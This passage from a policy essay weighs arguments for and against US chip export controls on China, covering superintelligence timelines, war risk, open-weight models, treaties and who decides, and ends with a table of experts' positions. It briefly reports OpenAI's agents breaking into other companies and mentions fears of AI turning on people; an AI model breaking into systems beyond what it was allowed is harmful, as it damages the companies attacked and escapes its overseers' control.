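| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Less useful, and possibly harmful | |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | | |

MacCarthy's conclusion depends on catching up being easy, as well as on his answer to the first question. In the fifth world there is no superintelligence, yet Sullivan and Feldman would keep the controls, because catching up is hard and slowing China still helps. MacCarthy has some evidence that catching up is easy, such as Chinese models that match American ones at programming, and Graylin adds that a Chinese food delivery company recently trained a very large model on 50,000 Huawei chips. But Chinese models are still several months behind in government tests, and nobody knows how far behind they would be without distillation.

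Later events are hard to reconcile with his claim that progress had stalled. Within months Anthropic had declared its Mythos model too dangerous to release to the public. According to Graylin, the Commerce Department made Anthropic take a model offline over fears about hacking, and required approval for each customer of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Then OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, and the heads of research at the leading laboratories signed a statement about automating their own field. These events don't prove that superintelligence is near, because hacking is only one skill and the companies have reasons to make their products sound powerful.

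Graylin argues more carefully that ten times as much computing power might only halve a model's error rate, whereas one change to an algorithm can bring a larger gain. This supports the idea that chips matter less than Washington thinks, but it is no reason to expect AI to stop improving. Researchers also need chips to find better algorithms. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) goes further and rejects the whole theory of superintelligence. It cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that countries gain power more by using a technology throughout their economies than by inventing it first.

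Uncertainty about timing can favour the controls. Suppose dropping needed controls would do ten times as much harm as keeping useless ones. A government should then keep the controls if it thinks the chance that they are needed is above one in eleven. Sullivan and Feldman recommend this kind of hedge against the worst scenarios, even for people who think those scenarios unlikely.

But the sum assumes that the controls do no harm if superintelligence is near, and Triolo believes that is when they do the most harm. Unlike MacCarthy, he expects human-level AI soon, and he fears that China's government might attack Taiwan or American data centres if it believed it was about to lose. Better evidence that superintelligence is coming would therefore weaken MacCarthy's case against the controls and strengthen Triolo's.

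### Which danger matters most

People who mainly fear losing control of AI worry most about the leading American companies, so Soares and his colleagues at MIRI want limits that bind American developers too. Others in the safety camp count on the export controls to give those companies more time.

People who mainly fear war may see the controls as part of the danger. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris in which former officials, academics and AI researchers played the governments involved. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator told the players that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. Because the moderator decided this, the game is evidence of what its designers expect but little evidence of how Beijing would act.

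Graylin is more worried about terrorists and criminal hackers than about governments. He thinks the United States and China would hesitate to use a very powerful AI against each other for the same reason they have not used nuclear weapons against each other. He sees a "non-zero chance" that AI will turn on people, but is certain that small groups will misuse it.

Chip controls aimed at a country do little about small groups, who need few chips. Graylin's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its 93 million parameters take up less than half a gigabyte, so it fits on a laptop. Predicting a protein's shape is a long way from building a virus, though, and larger models may be much more useful to an attacker. Controls on Chinese developers can still help a little by delaying the release of dangerous open-weight models.

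Anthropic also warns that governments could use AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to change the balance of power between countries. It calls the export controls "incredibly successful" at protecting America's lead. Somebody who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as losing control of AI will accept more risk to prevent it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call this attitude high enmity in their race model, where it makes developers less careful.

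### Whether to release the weights

Triolo wants the whole industry to move to open-weight models partly so that Washington and Beijing do not misjudge how close the other is to human-level AI. If companies published their models, foreign governments could test them and would have less reason to panic.

That would show governments the models a company had released, but not those it was still training or holding back, which a nervous rival would most want to see. The rival would learn more from inspections of data centres.

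The safety objection is that nobody can recall a released model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer, fix a fault or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of these things. Graylin says that people have made about 200,000 variants of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, by retraining or shrinking the original. He presents this as a strength of open models because it lets researchers worldwide improve them, but it also makes recall hopeless. His position is a little awkward, since the small groups he fears most gain most from a model that nobody can switch off.

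Chip controls cannot solve this problem either. The delivery company's model has 1.6 trillion parameters. Storing them would take the memory of about 20 H100s at one byte each, or about ten at half a byte, not counting working memory. Ten chips is below the 16-chip threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty requires registration. A rule could still stop someone from training a stronger model, but it would have little effect on people running one that was already public.

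In the summer of 2026, a group of companies and researchers published a letter supporting open weights, but Anthropic did not sign it. According to Willison (2026), Amodei responded three days later by warning about cyberattacks, biological attacks and powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. He also wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models. He mainly asked for action against distillation. Such action would slow Chinese developers without stopping them from publishing.

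Few Chinese developers seem to release their models on government orders. Graylin says officials scolded DeepSeek's founder for publishing such a good model, then changed their minds when the world admired it. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba now keep some of their models closed. Beijing might therefore agree to restrict the release of the most dangerous models, since it also has to worry about who could use them. Such a deal would suit most safety advocates but would require Triolo to give up part of his programme.

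### Who may decide how much computing power China gets

By the Federal Reserve estimate, China has less than a fifth as much high-end AI compute as the United States. It also has about four times as many people, so computing power per person is about 22 times as high in America. Washington is trying to keep the total gap wide, and people in China have no say in that policy. Triolo complains that American officials focus on a hypothetical military advantage and almost never mention what AI could do for Chinese health care or climate research.

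The simplest defence of the controls is that nobody has a right to buy an American chip, and a seller may refuse a customer who might use the goods against them. This defence is weaker for the November rule on remote access, which can stop a Malaysian company from renting chips it already owns to a Chinese customer, even though both want the deal.

Another defence of the controls is that the Chinese government is a dictatorship. Kulacki, who opposes the restrictions, agrees that the Communist Party sees AI as one of many tools for governing every part of people's lives. But chip controls also take computing power away from the people they are supposed to protect. Sullivan, who helped design the controls, and Feldman accept that many countries would be uneasy if one country had a monopoly on superintelligence, and would doubt that Washington would use it responsibly.

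A treaty like MIRI's draft, with equal limits and a veto for both the United States and China, would give China a say but still leave out everyone else. India, for example, would have to either accept limits it could not change without both powers' consent or lose access to chips. Equal limits would also preserve some of America's head start, because people could keep using the models that American companies had already trained.

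The question of who decides also arises inside the United States. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI and signed "Pacing the Frontier", wants democratic governments to decide how fast AI develops, and thinks the public needs to know much more about what the companies are doing. But he and the other signatories addressed their request only to the US government. Chinese officials could see even a sincere offer to build shared tools as an American plan to control them, unless Chinese engineers took part from the start.

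### Where people stand

Some positions in both camps are more moderate than the arguments suggest. Triolo, in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, accepts export controls as an important tool and asks for clearer definitions and thresholds that change with the industry. He has also proposed lifting the controls on memory chips. On the other side, Sullivan and Feldman would support a joint slowdown in some of the possible worlds they describe.

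The table shows what people have asked for on five practical choices. A blank cell means no clear statement was found, and a general call for "tight controls" does not count as a position on inference chips. Tracking and inference chips have the most blanks, perhaps because debate has mostly focused on selling the most powerful chips. Critics of export controls have also said little about limits on American training, although the leading models are American.

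| | Restrict training chips for China | Restrict inference chips for China | Track chips | Limit training in the US | Sign a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Only if China stays outside the treaty | Same rule | Yes, with a shared register | Yes, with a ban above 10^24 operations | Yes |
| Anthropic and Amodei | Yes | | | Yes, through agreed limits on the pace of progress | Yes, as far as each side can check the other |
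| "Pacing the Frontier" | | | | Wants the option | Wants an international effort to build the tools |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | | | Yes | Oppose a crash programme for superintelligence | Hope that deterrence leads to verification |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Yes, if catching up is hard and China is racing | | | In some worlds | Possible in some worlds |
| MacCarthy | Loosen, and allow the H200 | | | | Prefers technical cooperation, with chips left out |
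| Triolo | Only the most advanced | Loosen, as a first gesture | | | Wants talks and global safety rules |
| Graylin | No | | | Accepts regulation, and wants one shared project | Wants hotlines and shared warnings |
| Werner, Quincy Institute | No, because they shut China out | | | | |
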